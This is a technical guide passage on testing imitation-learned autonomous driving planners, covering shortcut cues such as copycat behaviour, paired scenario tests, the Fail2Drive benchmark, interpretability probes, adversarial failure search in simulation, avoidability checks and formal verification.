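A planner that waits at every simulated left turn may be responding to the oncoming car or to the fact that it is already stationary, since a car that is stationary at one moment in the recordings is almost always stationary at the next. Either planner passes a test for yielding, but one that relies on being stationary may never turn when the road clears. To tell them apart, the assessor needs scenarios in which the two cues do not occur together.

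### Causal confusion and the vehicle's own past motion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on such images can predict braking from the light and learn nothing about pedestrians. When the network itself drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so the light can't prompt it to start braking. The network would drive better if it were trained with the dashboard covered.

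The dashboard is hypothetical, but the researchers produced the same effect in simple games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In Pong, this lowered the error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the score in play. Held-out recordings cannot expose the fault, because the light and the braking occur together in them too. Training fits p(a | x), the probability of the driver's action a given the observation x. Safe driving needs p(a | do(x)), the probability of that action when somebody sets part of x by hand. Switching the light on by hand would not make a human driver brake, so the light is not a cause of braking.

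The second standard case is the vehicle's own past motion. On an ordinary road, a planner can imitate drivers well by simply continuing that motion. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. In *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Cheng, Chen and colleagues measured how much it harms performance on nuPlan by training one planner design with different information about the ego vehicle.

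| Information about the ego vehicle | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.3 | 61.0 | 59.9 |
| Current position, heading, speed, acceleration and steering | 88.5 | 83.3 | 77.5 |
| Current position and heading only | 81.1 | 86.0 | 79.4 |

The planner with the least information drove best and had the worst open-loop score. The middle planner also relied on shortcuts. When the researchers changed only its steering-angle input during one left turn, from 0.15 to 0.5 radians, it planned a path off the road. Hiding parts of this input at random during training raised its score in reactive traffic to 80.6. The paper gives two baselines for the same planner, so the gain is either three or six points.

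The shortcut in the left-turn example also occurs in practice. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) call it the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. The vehicle stops, for instance at a red light, and then doesn't start again. The share of test drives that failed this way rose with the amount of training data, so a developer's promise to fix it with more recordings of the same kind deserves some scepticism.

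### Changing one factor at a time

A *paired test* uses two versions of a scenario that differ in a single factor. The assessor runs the planner in both and takes the difference:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i^{\text{control}}-y_i^{\text{changed}}\big)$$

Here y is 1 if the planner passes and 0 if it fails, and n is the number of pairs. The road, the traffic and the difficulty of the manoeuvre are the same within each pair, so a large Δ means that the planner depends on the factor that changed.

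This reasoning fails if more than one thing changes. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, kept the first second of motion in 3,888 recorded scenarios and added new destinations, which gave about 9,100 scenarios. An imitation-trained planner reached its goal in 51% of the original scenarios and 21% of the enlarged set. It is unclear how much of this drop comes from copying, because the planner never received the destination as an input. When the researchers picked whichever of its six proposed paths ended nearest the goal, the success rate was 31%. The new destinations may also require more turns and lane changes, which are rarer in recordings.

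A planner is sometimes right to depend on a factor. *CausalVAD* (2026) sets a planner's speed input to zero, finds that its error rises sharply and concludes that it relies on a shortcut. But a car at 50 km/h needs more distance to stop than a slower one, so any sensible planner would depend on its speed. The assessor therefore needs to decide before the test which factors should matter. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) bases that decision on physics and geometry instead of on patterns in the data, and applies it to a finished planner without retraining. An assessor can apply a simple version by hand. For example, a parked car that can't reach the ego vehicle's path within a few seconds should not change the plan.

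### PlanT 2.0 and the missing cones

Changing one factor is easiest when the planner's input is a list of objects. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) presents such a planner for CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. The planner learned by imitating a rule-based expert and receives the type, position, size and speed of nearby objects directly from the simulator.

The planner had learned to swerve for cones regardless of where they stood. When the researchers moved a construction site from the ego vehicle's lane to the opposite lane, the planner still steered around it as if it were straight ahead. They returned the site to the ego lane and deleted the cones but left the large warning sign, and the planner did not react.

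Another shortcut matters more for Boston. With oncoming traffic in the other lane, the planner correctly waited behind an obstacle. When the researchers rotated the stationary ego vehicle by 10 to 15 degrees, the planner switched to driving at normal speed, although the oncoming cars were still there. In the training data, the expert turned out only when the road was clear, so a turned vehicle always meant a clear road. A planner with this shortcut would pull out around a double-parked van and carry on even if a car then came round the bend.

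Removing a suspect input doesn't necessarily solve the problem. PlanT 2.0 does not receive its own speed because early versions with that input drove worse, but it seems to use the speed limit as a substitute. When the researchers raised the limit from 50 to 120 km/h and changed nothing else, the planned stopping point moved closer to a crossing pedestrian.

If a camera-based planner drives into the warning sign, it may have failed to detect the sign, or it may have detected the sign and planned a path through it, and these faults need different repairs. The simulator gave PlanT 2.0 the sign's exact position, so the fault must lie in planning. This inference holds only for objects in the input. PlanT 2.0 also hit roadside fences, but those collisions show that its input lacked necessary information, since it did not include fences. For a Boston planner that takes tracked objects as input,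 the assessor can likewise supply true positions. Testing an end-to-end planner requires editing the images or changing the simulated world, and a failure could then come from either detection or planning.

### What Fail2Drive measured

PlanT 2.0's designers found these faults mostly by looking at individual plans. In *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), they turned the approach into a closed-loop benchmark with 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. Each pair has a control route with a familiar situation and a changed route at the same place with the same traffic. The changes fall into 17 new scenario classes, such as unusual obstacles, animals in place of pedestrians, and construction sites with parts missing. The researchers ran each planner with three random seeds, and the table gives the percentage of routes completed successfully.

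| Planner | Input | Control | Changed | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera, language model | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8% |
| Orion | Six cameras, language model | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5% |
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7% |
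| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0% |
| Rule-based expert | Simulator state | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.8% |

The success rate of the seven learned planners fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, or about 15 percentage points. A small drop is not always a good sign, because the success rate of a planner that already fails the control cannot fall much further. Orion, for example, had the smallest drop of the learned planners but completed fewer changed routes than four other planners.

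The expert serves as a check that the scenarios can be solved. It completed 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of the learned planners' failures were avoidable. Its higher completion rate is not evidence that rules generalise better than learning, because Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the expert's rules to cover the new scenarios.

For the breakdown by type of change, they used the harmonic mean of the success rate (SR) and CARLA's driving score (DS), which combines route completion with penalties for infractions:

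$$HM=\frac{2\cdot DS\cdot SR}{DS+SR}$$

The mean is zero whenever the success rate is zero, however far the vehicle got. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at ordinary construction sites and 0 after the researchers removed the cones and left the warning sign, which confirms the earlier finding in closed loop. TransFuser++ relied on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it. To decide which training examples to ask for, an assessor needs to know which cue each planner relies on, not just that both fail at altered construction sites.

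The four strongest planners lost little performance in two of the four categories. When the reason to brake looked different, such as a zebra walking across the road or a sticker on a stop sign, their scores fell by 7% on average. They handled animals with long, human-like legs better than pigs or crocodiles. When the change was irrelevant, such as a crowd standing on the pavement, their scores fell by about 4% on average. PlanT 2.0 lost 14% in this category, partly because it swerved for construction sites and even a mailbox that did not block its path.

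Unfamiliar obstacles that the vehicle had to steer around reduced the four planners' performance by 34% on average. The largest drop, 54%, came in scenarios that needed unfamiliar behaviour, such as stopping at a completely blocked road. This drop is weaker evidence of shortcuts than its size suggests. The control for the blocked road is the same road with nothing on it, so blocking the road also changes the manoeuvre required. A planner might therefore fail because it never learned to stop and wait, rather than because it relies on the wrong cue. Removing the cones, by contrast, changes a cue without changing the required manoeuvre.

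The 100 pairs cover 17 classes, about six pairs per class, so results for a single class are at most suggestive. CARLA's standard scenarios also reuse a small set of objects and layouts, which probably encourages shortcuts more than varied street recordings do. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation. Fail2Drive is good evidence that high benchmark scores can hide shortcuts, but it provides no estimate of how many the Boston planner has.

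### Designing a paired test for one competence

The Boston list includes passing a stopped vehicle by using the opposing lane, and PlanT 2.0 suggests a shortcut to look for in this maneuver. The assessor first names the proper reason for waiting, an oncoming car, and the possible shortcut, the ego vehicle's own heading. The assessor can then search the training data for cases where the two cues call for different actions, such as recordings where a driver began to pull out and then stopped. If there are none, the planner had no opportunity to learn which cue to follow.

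The test then needs four versions of each scenario.

| Oncoming car | Ego vehicle's heading | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 40 metres away | Along the lane | Wait |
| 40 metres away | Turned 15° towards the opposing lane | Wait |
| None | Along the lane | Pass |
| None | Turned 15° towards the opposing lane | Pass |

The first two rows form the pair that tests for the shortcut. The last two are needed because a planner that always waits would get both of the first two right. The assessor should place the turned vehicle far enough to the right that no part of it crosses the centre line. Otherwise waiting could cause a crash, and the pair would differ in more than the heading. A rule-based expert or a reference driver should then complete all four versions.

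A fifth version, the *control pair*, repeats the first row with an irrelevant change of similar size, such as removing a parked car 60 metres behind. Some planners react to any disturbance, and simulations vary from run to run. The control pair measures how often the response flips for those reasons alone.

Only pairs in which the response flips help show whether the planner relies on the cue. If the heading made no difference, flips in either direction would be equally likely. Six flips would then all go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. For five flips the probability is about 6%, above the usual 5% limit, so the test needs at least six. If the shortcut affects one site in five, testing 50 sites gives a 95% chance of at least six flips. Suppose the planner waits at 47 of 50 sites with the vehicle straight and at 33 with it turned, with 15 flips from waiting to driving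 and one the other way. A split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 2,000 tests. If the response flips at only three sites in the control pair, two one way and one the other, the assessor can conclude that the planner uses its heading as a cue.

If the planner or traffic model has random elements, it would be reasonable to run each version five times and take the majority result. The random seeds should match across versions, although this helps only until the vehicle's behaviour diverges. Fifty sites, five versions and five runs make 1,250 simulations of 15 seconds, or about five hours of driving. Extra runs at the same site do not make up for having too few sites. An assessor who tests twenty cues should expect one to pass the 5% limit by chance, and should repeat any positive result on new sites.

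The result applies to the network the assessor tested. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same planner with different random seeds and found that its success rate in dense traffic varied by up to 42%. One version tended to hit cars from behind, while another often stopped for no reason.

### Looking inside the network

Paired tests examine only cues that somebody suspects. Adversarial search can find unexpected failures but does not identify the cues that caused them. Methods that examine the network's internal activations can suggest cues to test, but the assessor has to know whether each method shows that the planner *uses* the information or only that the information is *present* in the network.

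A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a network's activations. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* used probes to read where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later, on a grid of 64 cells. The probes did better on the trained networks' activations than on the raw input, so the networks had computed something about other vehicles' motion. This does not show that the planner used the information, because a planner can carry information that never affects its plan. An assessor can also learn from a probe's failure. Before near-collisions, the probes often could not read the dangerous vehicle's movement until late, which suggests that the planner lacked the information when it needed it.

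The same study also removed surrounding vehicles at random. The planners drove worse, even when no other vehicles were left and driving should have been easier. This shows that they rely on surrounding vehicles, apparently in the wrong way, although an empty road may be unfamiliar to a network trained in traffic.

*Attribution* measures how strongly each input affects the plan, whereas data attribution traces behaviour to training examples. Cheng and colleagues computed the gradient of the plan's end point with respect to speed, acceleration and steering angle. A large gradient shows that the planner uses an input, but gradients only measure the effect of small changes around the current input. If a planner is waiting for an oncoming car, moving that car by ten centimetres barely changes the plan, so the gradient is close to zero, even though deleting the car would make the planner go. Deleting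 or altering whole objects avoids this weakness and is a paired test on a single plan.

An *intervention* changes the activations and measures the effect on the plan. This usually requires interpretable features, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse autoencoders* address this by approximating the activations x as Dz, where D is a learned dictionary with more entries than x has dimensions and z is a list of mostly zero weights (*Driving the Wrong Way*, 2026). Each dictionary entry ideally stands for one concept.

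Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, applied this to a planner with one camera. Groups of features identified the intended route (left, right or straight) with 98.3% accuracy. Because the route was one of the planner's inputs, this is less impressive than it sounds. It also shows only that the features contain the route, not that the planner uses it. They then combined 9,000 images with three routes and two histories of past motion. The image, including its interactions with the other two inputs, accounted for 33% of the variation in the features, and route and past motion accounted for the rest. These shares depend heavily on how different the two chosen histories were, so a low share for the image is not enough to conclude that the planner is a copycat.

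The stronger evidence came from turning single features up and down, which shifted the planned path sideways or changed the braking in a regular way. This shows that the plan responds to those features, but not that they determine it at their normal strength, and the researchers never executed the plans. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* has a similar limit. Correcting a network's mistaken prediction of another car moved the ego vehicle's plan back towards the right path, but the researchers read that plan from the activations with a second probe instead of having the vehicle drive it.

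Planners with a language model can also explain their decisions. These explanations are the easiest evidence to obtain but the weakest, because the network learns to imitate explanations just as it learns to imitate its other outputs. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) argues that standard driving metrics cannot show whether such planners reason about causes or have learned shortcuts through language. In Fail2Drive, SimLingo often slowed behind pedestrians walking on the road while its text described a car or cyclist that did not exist, and it collided in 87% of those scenarios. An explanation alone therefore does not establish that the planner has information about a cue or uses it to plan.

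The assessor can still run the paired test on the text. If the Boston planner's stated reason for waiting is the oncoming car, removing the car should change both the text and the plan. If the text changes but the vehicle keeps waiting, the stated reason was not why the vehicle waited.

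## Searching for failures

Paired tests and fixed scenario sets cover only what somebody thought to test. In a failure search, a program chooses the situations. It changes a scenario repeatedly, guided by how close the planner came to failing, until the planner fails. For the Boston left turn, the program might vary the oncoming car's speed and when its driver brakes or accelerates.

### The problem in formal terms

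Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the usual formulation. A *disturbance* is anything in the simulation that the search may change, such as another car's acceleration or an error in its measured position. Let x be the sequence of disturbances in one run and ψ the requirement. The simulator, with the planner inside it, turns x into a sequence of states f(x). *Falsification* means finding any x for which f(x) violates ψ. A search for the most likely failure also needs a model p(x) of how probable the disturbances are:

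$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;p(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)\notin\psi$$

The probability matters because almost any planner will crash if the other drivers try hard enough to hit it.

Trying disturbances at random takes too long when failures are rare, so the search should be guided by a function c(x) that falls as a run gets closer to failure. Common choices are the smallest distance between the vehicles and the robustness of a temporal-logic rule. One way to favour likely failures is to minimise c(x) − λp(x), where p(x) is the run's likelihood and the assessor picks the weight λ. However, this can rank a likely near miss ahead of an unlikely crash. Suppose a crash (c = 0) has a relative likelihood of 0.1 and a near miss at half a metre (c = 0.5) has a relative likelihood of 0.9. With λ = 1, the crash scores −0.1 and the near miss scores −0.4, which is lower. Corso and colleagues also describe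 an objective that counts likelihood only once a run has failed, which avoids the problem.

### Optimising the parameters of a scenario

In the simplest kind of search, the assessor describes a scenario by a few numbers, each with a range. An optimiser then proposes values, runs the simulation and uses the resulting score to propose better ones. An evolutionary algorithm combines and mutates the lowest-scoring scenarios so far. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results and uses that model to choose the next run. It can also handle simulations whose results vary from run to run.

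These methods need only one number from each run, so they work even if the developer supplies the planner and simulator as sealed software. They miss any failure that the parameters cannot express. For example, a cut-in described by five numbers does not include a driver who hesitates halfway across. Letting the search set the other car's acceleration and steering ten times a second for five seconds would allow hesitation, but the search would then have to choose 100 numbers instead of five, and the search space grows exponentially with the length of the scenario. The optimiser can also settle on a near miss that no small change makes more dangerous, even though a crash exists elsewhere in the search space.

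Corso and colleagues describe path-planning methods that reuse parts of earlier runs to search long scenarios more efficiently. Most of these need a simulator that can replay a run exactly or restart from a given state, which is awkward with a planner that starts from random noise.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) treats the search as a game in which an opponent chooses the disturbances at each time step. AST uses reinforcement learning or tree search to look for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, demonstrated the general framework on an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

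Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. The car followed a modified Intelligent Driver Model that ignored pedestrians until they were in the road. The opponent controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors. At each step it received

$$r=-\log(1+M)$$

where M measures how far the disturbance is from the expected one, in units of its normal spread. (The expected pedestrian holds a steady course.) A run without a collision cost the opponent 10,000 points plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian, which drew early attempts closer to the car.

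This reward is only a proxy for probability and can rank a less likely failure above a more likely one. The penalty is 6.9 points for ten steps that are each one unit from normal, but only 2.4 for a single step ten units from normal, so the search favors the single violent movement. Under the bell-shaped model the researchers assumed, the ten mild steps are vastly more probable. An assessor should recompute the likelihood of each failure from that model.

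| Pedestrians | Simulator steps, tree search (average per run) | Simulator steps, reinforcement learning | Who was to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, starting 2 m from the lane centre | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | Pedestrian |
| One, starting 4 m from the lane centre | 18,500 | 0.8 million | Car |
| Two | 16.1 million | 1 million | A pedestrian |

Koren and colleagues report that reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search needed, but they multiplied the tree-search averages by 100 to represent the runs needed for confidence in the result. Even with that multiplication, the claim is false for the middle row, where the ratio is 43%. In all three scenarios, reinforcement learning found collisions that were more probable than those found by tree search.

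AST needs a believable probability model for every road user it controls. The reinforcement-learning version also read positions and speeds from the simulator and needed a new search for each starting condition. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) set out to remove both drawbacks of that version in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*. More seriously, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that AST tends to return the same types of failure repeatedly, often ones that no driver could have avoided. Adding knowledge about driving to the reward gave them a larger and more varied set of failures.

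### Searching inside a model of traffic

An opponent that controls acceleration directly can produce driving that no human would. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, instead searched inside a model trained on recorded traffic. Their method, STRIVE, represents the future motion of each road user by a short list of numbers z, called a latent vector, which a network turns into a trajectory. Ordinary driving corresponds to values of z that are probable under the model. In simplified form, the search minimises

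$$c\big(\text{planner},\,\text{trajectories}(z)\big)-\lambda\log p(z)$$

so it looks for a collision while staying close to traffic that the model considers normal. The collisions included cars that changed lane, turned in front of the planner or pulled into oncoming traffic. For comparison, Rempe and colleagues ran a search without the traffic model, limited only by how a vehicle can physically move. Its attackers drove less realistically, and it was harder to find a way for the ego vehicle to escape them.

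The method needs a large set of recordings from the right kind of traffic. A model trained on recordings from Singapore would not naturally generate an oncoming driver who behaves like one in Boston. The method can also miss failures in scenes it doesn't search, and Rempe and colleagues kept fewer than 500 scenes, using rules of thumb to select those likely to produce a useful collision.

Later work tries to make the danger realistic. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) groups risky situations into clusters in the latent space and steers the traffic towards a chosen cluster. An assessor could use this to request one kind of risk at a time. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) criticises searches like STRIVE's for ignoring the real-world distribution of dangerous situations. The paper's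 model learns from both ordinary and critical scenarios, and produced many near misses while the traffic stayed realistic by the paper's other measures. Sampling dangerous traffic in this way gives more believable threats but does not target the weaknesses of a particular planner.

### Guided diffusion

A diffusion model generates trajectories by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. *Guidance* adjusts each step to lower an objective, such as the distance between an attacking car and the ego vehicle. In *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (2025), the planner controls the ego vehicle, the diffusion model controls all other traffic, and a selection step favours physically feasible samples.

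Guidance makes it easier to ask for a particular kind of attack, but someone has to write the objective and tune its weights. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that each new scenario type needs its own terms, and that a sample can score well on the objective without being a valid test. When they tried guidance, the next denoising step pulled the edited vehicles back towards ordinary driving. They also report that in models that generate the ego vehicle along with the traffic, a term that keeps the ego vehicle safe also pushes the attacker away, which cancels the attack.

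### When a collision shows nothing about the planner

In two of Koren and colleagues' three crosswalk scenarios, the pedestrian walked into the car's path in a way that gave the designers nothing to fix. The search had worked as specified, since the researchers had defined a failure as any collision. They suggest counting only collisions for which the vehicle was responsible, which requires a formal model of blame.

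Zhang and colleagues hold that an automated vehicle should tolerate some misbehaviour by others, that the ODD should state how much, and that anything beyond that limit is outside the ODD. They concede that the boundary may be vague. An assessor can make it more precise by setting limits before the search starts. For Boston, the assessor might allow an oncoming driver to exceed the speed limit by 15 km/h and to brake at up to 6 m/s², but not to steer into the ego vehicle's lane.

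Within those limits, evaluators still need to check whether a feasible response would have prevented each collision. STRIVE holds the attacker's path fixed and searches for a path for the ego vehicle that avoids the collision. If no such path exists, the scenario is not a useful test. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) pairs each generated threat with an avoidance path and rejects moving head-on threats when no feasible swerve exists.

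Both checks are too generous because they compute the escape using the attacker's entire future motion. The ego vehicle may escape by moving aside a second before the threat is observable. A fairer check keeps the ego vehicle on its original path until the threat is observable, adds a reaction time, and then applies a fixed response such as braking.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 36 km/h (10 m/s) when a parked car pulls out and stops 20 metres ahead. With a reaction time of 0.6 seconds, 14 metres remain, and stopping requires a deceleration of 10²/(2 × 14) ≈ 3.6 m/s². This is easily achievable on a dry road, so the collision is avoidable. If the car stops 12 metres ahead, 6 metres remain and the vehicle would need 8.3 m/s², which is about the limit of the tyres. A swerve might still work, so failing the braking check doesn't prove that a collision is unavoidable.

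Lee's framework also has a variant that searches for failures of one system that another does not share. If the other system is a reference driver, this variant finds only failures that a competent driver would have avoided.

### Solving the attack before the response

Zeng and colleagues build the avoidability check into the search. They write each scenario, such as a car ahead braking, as a set of temporal-logic clauses and specify which vehicle each clause may move.

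1. It starts from a *seed*, an ordinary five-second scene in which the ego vehicle has no collision.
2. It makes the smallest change to the lead car's motion that has it brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for a second, so that an ego vehicle that did not react would hit it.
3. It finds the moment when the attack becomes observable, here 2 m/s² of braking sustained for 0.4 seconds, and keeps the ego vehicle on its original path for another 0.6 seconds.
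4. It solves the ego vehicle's response with the attack fixed.
5. A monitor checks every clause and accepts or rejects the result.

The separation was essential. The method produced valid scenarios in 71% of attempts, but when the researchers let each clause move both vehicles, the rate fell to 1%. When they kept the clauses separate but solved both vehicles together, the attacker kept adjusting to the ego vehicle's response. In 41% of the cut-ins it collided with an ego vehicle that did not react, although the specification required only an unsafe gap.

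Of the 204 scenarios that the monitor accepted, 203 also passed a separate set of checks. The checks share no code with the specification, but the same team wrote them. The monitor is strict and rejected 81 of the 284 scenarios that passed the checks. In all 284, braking alone at no more than 2.0 m/s² after the reaction time would have prevented the collision. Drivers brake that hard in everyday traffic, so a competent planner should be able to avoid these collisions.

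The researchers then ran planners on 100 valid scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenes, and on the 100 unedited seeds. A planner fails if it has an at-fault collision or leaves the drivable area. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Planner | Generated scenarios | Seeds | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 13% (8–20) | 3% (0–7) | 10 (3–18) |
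| Flow Planner (learned) | 18% (8–28) | 4% (1–8) | 15 (5–25) |
| Reactive planner, for reference | 8% (3–14) | 1% (0–4) | 7 (2–12) |

All three planners failed more often once the attack was added, and the intervals for the differences exclude zero. The results don't establish that Flow Planner is worse than Diffusion Planner, because their intervals overlap almost completely. The seed figures are also too favorable, because each CommonRoad seed uses Diffusion Planner's own plan for the ego vehicle, and the researchers dropped every scene in which that plan collided or left the road (37% of the full set).

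Diffusion Planner's 13% failure rate depends on how severe the attacks are, so it is not the rate at which the planner would fail in traffic. The researchers raised the severity so that an ego vehicle that had not reacted would need to brake at more than 4 m/s² to stop behind the lead car. On the CommonRoad braking scenarios, Diffusion Planner's failure rate rose from 9% to 28% and Flow Planner's from 14% to 57%. These percentages are useful for comparing planners on identical scenarios, or for finding how severe an attack a planner can handle.

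The main gap for Boston is left turns. In this study's turning scenarios, the *attacker* turns across the ego vehicle's path, and only four of these scenarios reached the planner test on nuScenes, a second dataset. Diffusion Planner's failure rate was 50 percentage points higher on those four than on their seeds, with an interval from 0 to 100. The study found no usable recorded scene of the reverse case, in which the ego vehicle turns across the path of an oncoming car.

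Zeng and colleagues list further limits. Every evaluated scenario has only one attacker. The data contain no traffic-signal states and no parked cars that pull out. The planners all take trajectories as input, so the study provides no evidence about camera-based systems. The method produced valid scenarios for 11 of the 16 American pre-crash types that the data could represent. Those 11 types account for 47% of crashes, and four of them had only one valid attempt.

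### From collisions to failure modes

A search may return hundreds of collisions caused by a handful of faults. Rempe and colleagues grouped theirs by type of collision. For tracing causes, it is probably better to group collisions by the situation at the last moment they were avoidable, using the relative positions, speeds and headings and what the planner was doing. Two side impacts can look identical at contact even though the planner pulled out too early in one and stopped halfway across in the other.

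Each group is then a hypothesis about a fault, which the assessor can test by changing one factor. If the collisions stop when the oncoming car holds its speed, the planner probably can't handle an oncoming driver who accelerates. The assessor can query the training data to see whether it includes examples of this. The assessor assigns the failure mode to a row of the competence list, or adds a row if none fits.

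The number of collisions in a group reflects which scenarios the search tried, not how often the fault would matter on the road. If the Boston search returned 60 avoidable collisions in three groups, traffic data would provide the frequency of each group's scenarios, and crash statistics would provide the injury risks.

| Failure mode | Collisions found | Expected per million hours | Risk of serious injury | Serious injuries per million hours |
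|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns left although the oncoming car is accelerating | 41 | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Brakes late behind a slowing car | 13 | 200 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Pulls out around a van into an overtaking cyclist | 6 | 3,000 | 15% | 450 |

The cyclist case comes first, with a tenth of the collisions found. The table should also have a column for how difficult each failure was to avoid, because an easily avoidable failure is stronger evidence of a missing competence than one near the physical limit. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety* ranks scenarios by how complex it is to avoid the accident, and reports that the ranking agrees well with human intuition.

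### When to stop, and what an empty search means

In Koren and colleagues' first crosswalk scenario, reinforcement learning found a collision within 0.8 million simulator steps, while the tree search needed 4.9 million on average. An assessor who stopped the tree search after a million steps could easily have reported that the car had no failure in that scenario.

A search may find no failures for reasons other than a good planner. The budget may have been too small, or the objective function may have been flat, so that nothing guided the search. The failure may need a disturbance that the assessor excluded or a manoeuvre that the traffic model can't generate. An empty result therefore shows only that this search found no failures with this budget. It doesn't bound the failure rate, because a search doesn't pick its tests at random from real traffic.

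Coverage of the searched space gives some idea of how thorough the search was. Lay a grid with spacing δ over the disturbances, and let d_j be the distance from grid point j to the nearest test. Corso and colleagues' survey gives the measure

$$C=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\min(d_j,\,\delta)}{\delta}$$

where n is the number of grid points. Take gaps of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 metres as the grid, and suppose the search ran tests at 5, 6, 7 and 10 metres. The first two grid points have a distance of 0 and the other three reach the cap of 5, so the coverage is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. A search that has concentrated on one failure shows up as a low value. The survey also mentions stopping when coverage hardly grows with further tests, although a search that is stuck produces the same flat curve.

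Planting faults would also be a sensible way to test the search itself. The assessor could alter a copy of the planner so that it ignores oncoming cars travelling above 60 km/h, and see whether the search finds the fault within the budget. If it doesn't, finding no failures in the real planner is very weak evidence that it has none. A workable rule for Boston might be to fix the budget in advance, use at least two kinds of search, and stop when they have found every planted fault and the last 20 restarts have added no new failure mode. The report should state the ranges, the excluded disturbances and the number of runs along with the result.

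### Proving that no failure exists

Formal verification is the alternative that can show that there are no failures. It computes what a network can do for every input in a stated region, rather than trying inputs one by one.

A network with one input x and two hidden neurons shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. The neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1), and the braking command is the first minus the second. The assessor wants to prove that the command is never negative for x between 0 and 2. Over that range, the first neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the command lies between −1 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because it combines the lowest value of the first neuron with the highest value of the second, which never occur together. Splitting the range at x = 1 solves this. From 0 to 1, the second neuron is always 0, so the command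 is at least 0. From 1 to 2, the first neuron is at least 1 and the second at most 1, so the command is again at least 0.

Splitting can produce too many pieces to check. Halving the range of each of 100 inputs once gives 2¹⁰⁰ pieces, and although good verifiers avoid most splits, the worst case remains exponential.

The standard success in formal verification is the 2017 work by Katz and colleagues on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. One proof showed that when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast, the networks it covered never give "clear of conflict" the best score. Corso and colleagues, whose survey cites this work, judge networks with millions of parameters generally too large for such techniques. Later verifiers have handled some image classifiers of that size,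 but only for very small changes to a given image.

The method cannot yet be applied to current planners, and their size is only one reason. The proofs above cover a single output, but a collision develops over many. At ten plans a second, a 15-second left turn takes 150 plans, and for each one the proof must account for every position in which the previous plan could have left the vehicle. If the bounds on its position widen by only 5% per plan, an uncertainty of 10 centimetres grows to about 150 metres, which makes the proof useless. Verification also requires a mathematical model of how the oncoming driver may behave, and the proof covers only drivers who fit that model. Camera-based planners are even harder to verify because nobody has a formula for the set of all images that contain an oncoming car.

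An assessor can still ask for proofs of narrower claims. If the Boston planner has a hand-written safety layer, verifying that layer may be feasible, at least under stated assumptions about braking and sensor error. If a planner reads a list of objects and is small enough to verify, a verifier might show that, in one recorded scene, the first braking command stays the same wherever the oncoming car is within half a metre of its measured position. That would rule out one kind of erratic behaviour in that scene.

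## Checking that simulated results hold on the road

Closed-loop scores, paired tests and failure searches all depend on a simulator, so the assessor needs evidence that the real vehicle would behave the same way. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead. It causes *false confidence* when it is more benign than the road and so misses failures that would happen there, and *false alarms* when it produces failures that would not. False confidence is more dangerous for a release decision, while false alarms mostly waste engineers' time.

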